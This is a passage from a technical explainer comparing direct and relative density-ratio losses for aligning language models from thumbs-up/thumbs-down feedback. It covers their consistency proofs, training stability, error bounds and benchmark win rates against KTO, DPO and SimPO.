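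If t is one half, π and p̃ add up to 2π₀, and the loss simplifies to a constant minus E₊[log(π/π₀)] minus E₋[log(p̃/π₀)]. In other words, training fits π to the good responses and p̃ to the bad ones. (The full method adds a penalty for moving away from π₀.)

Here is an example with three possible responses to one prompt:

| Response | Original model | Chance that raters call it good | Share of good responses | Share of bad responses |
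|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 18% | 42% |
| C | 20% | 5% | 2% | 38% |

A method is statistically consistent if its result approaches the target as the data grow. Here the target is to give A, B and C 80%, 18% and 2% of the time. Higuchi and Suzuki prove that their loss without the penalty is consistent if the model is flexible enough and their assumptions hold. They don't need a Bradley-Terry model because they never predict which of two responses wins.

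Consistency doesn't guarantee that the target is the best one. In the example, reaching the target raises the share of good responses from 50% to about 70%, but always giving A would raise it to 80%. Reinforcement learning with the usual penalty would produce the same target if the reward were β log η, where η is the chance that raters call a response good.

The assumption that t is the same for every prompt is doubtful for thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, since some prompts are harder than others. It suits comparisons better, because if the original model wrote both responses and a rater always picks one, exactly half the responses to every prompt are winners. However, "good" then means "beat the other response", so the target depends on which responses are compared. Higuchi and Suzuki's experiments used public datasets of responses by other language models, which breaks the assumption that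 the responses came from π₀.

### Why training became unstable

The first version of this method had sudden spikes in the size of its training updates. The ratio p₋/p₊ is infinite for a response that raters never call good. The loss also has a hard limit, because with t at one half, p̃ equals 2π₀ − π, which reaches zero when a response becomes twice as likely as under the original model. Near that limit, a bad response causes a very large update. Higuchi and Suzuki solved this by passing each loss through a function that levels off at high values.

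Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, object that the consistency proof doesn't cover the modified loss. They compare the good responses with the original mixture instead of with the bad responses alone. This ratio, p₊/π₀, can never exceed 1/t. If ρ is the model's own ratio, π/π₀, the loss is

(1 + t) log(1 + ρ) − log ρ for a good response, and

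(1 − t) log(1 + ρ) for a bad one.

This comes from training a classifier to tell good responses from those of the original model, and then replacing the average over the original model with t times the average over good responses plus 1 − t times the average over bad ones. With t at one half, these are the forces with which one bad response pushes down its own log-probability:

| Probability relative to the original model | Direct method, before modification | Relative method |
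|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1.9 | 19 | 0.33 |
| 1.99 | 199 | 0.33 |

Training on a good response stops raising its probability once ρ reaches 1/t, which is 2 here. This keeps the new model close to the original without a separate penalty.

Takahashi and colleagues also prove a tighter error bound than Higuchi and Suzuki's, which divides by the square of the smallest probability of any good response. For a long response, this probability could be 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which multiplies the bound by 10²⁰⁰. The new bound avoids that factor. But both bounds apply to squared differences between the probabilities of whole responses. For long texts, these differences are tiny even if the model is bad, so a small bound is little evidence that a chatbot is good.

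### Results with and without pairs

Higuchi and Suzuki tested their method on four language models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters. It matched or beat both KTO and the classifier from Jung and colleagues on four of five benchmarks, which covered reasoning, mathematics, general knowledge and truthfulness. KTO was slightly better on the fifth, AlpacaEval, the only one in which a judge compares responses to everyday requests. When Higuchi and Suzuki split up a dataset of pairs and trained on the separate responses, their method did about as well as DPO trained on the intact pairs.

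Takahashi and colleagues used AlpacaEval to compare the methods on newer models, measuring win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, corrected for length. On a dataset where each prompt had only a good or a bad response, the relative method had the highest average win rate with all four language models, but its lead over both KTO and the direct method was statistically significant only for the two Llama models. With the larger Llama model, the relative method won 17.3% of comparisons, against 15.7% for the direct method and 9.3% for KTO.

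In the other dataset, each prompt had both a good and a bad response, so Takahashi and colleagues could also test DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't need the original model:

| Method | Uses pairs | Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | Qwen, 3 billion | Llama, 3 billion | Llama, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | No | 5.3% | 8.2% | 12.8% | 13.9% |
| Direct density ratio | No | 5.2% | 8.5% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
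| Relative density ratio | No | 5.3% | 8.8% | 12.7% | 17.1% |
| DPO | Yes | 7.1% | 12.4% | 10.1% | 16.0% |
| SimPO | Yes | 6.6% | 12.6% | 9.8% | 15.9% |

The methods that used pairs were clearly better with both Qwen models, but both density ratio methods beat them with both Llama models. All the methods learned from the same responses, so whether pairing helped seems to depend on the language model. But Takahashi and colleagues used one learning rate throughout, and tuning it separately for each method might change which methods did best.
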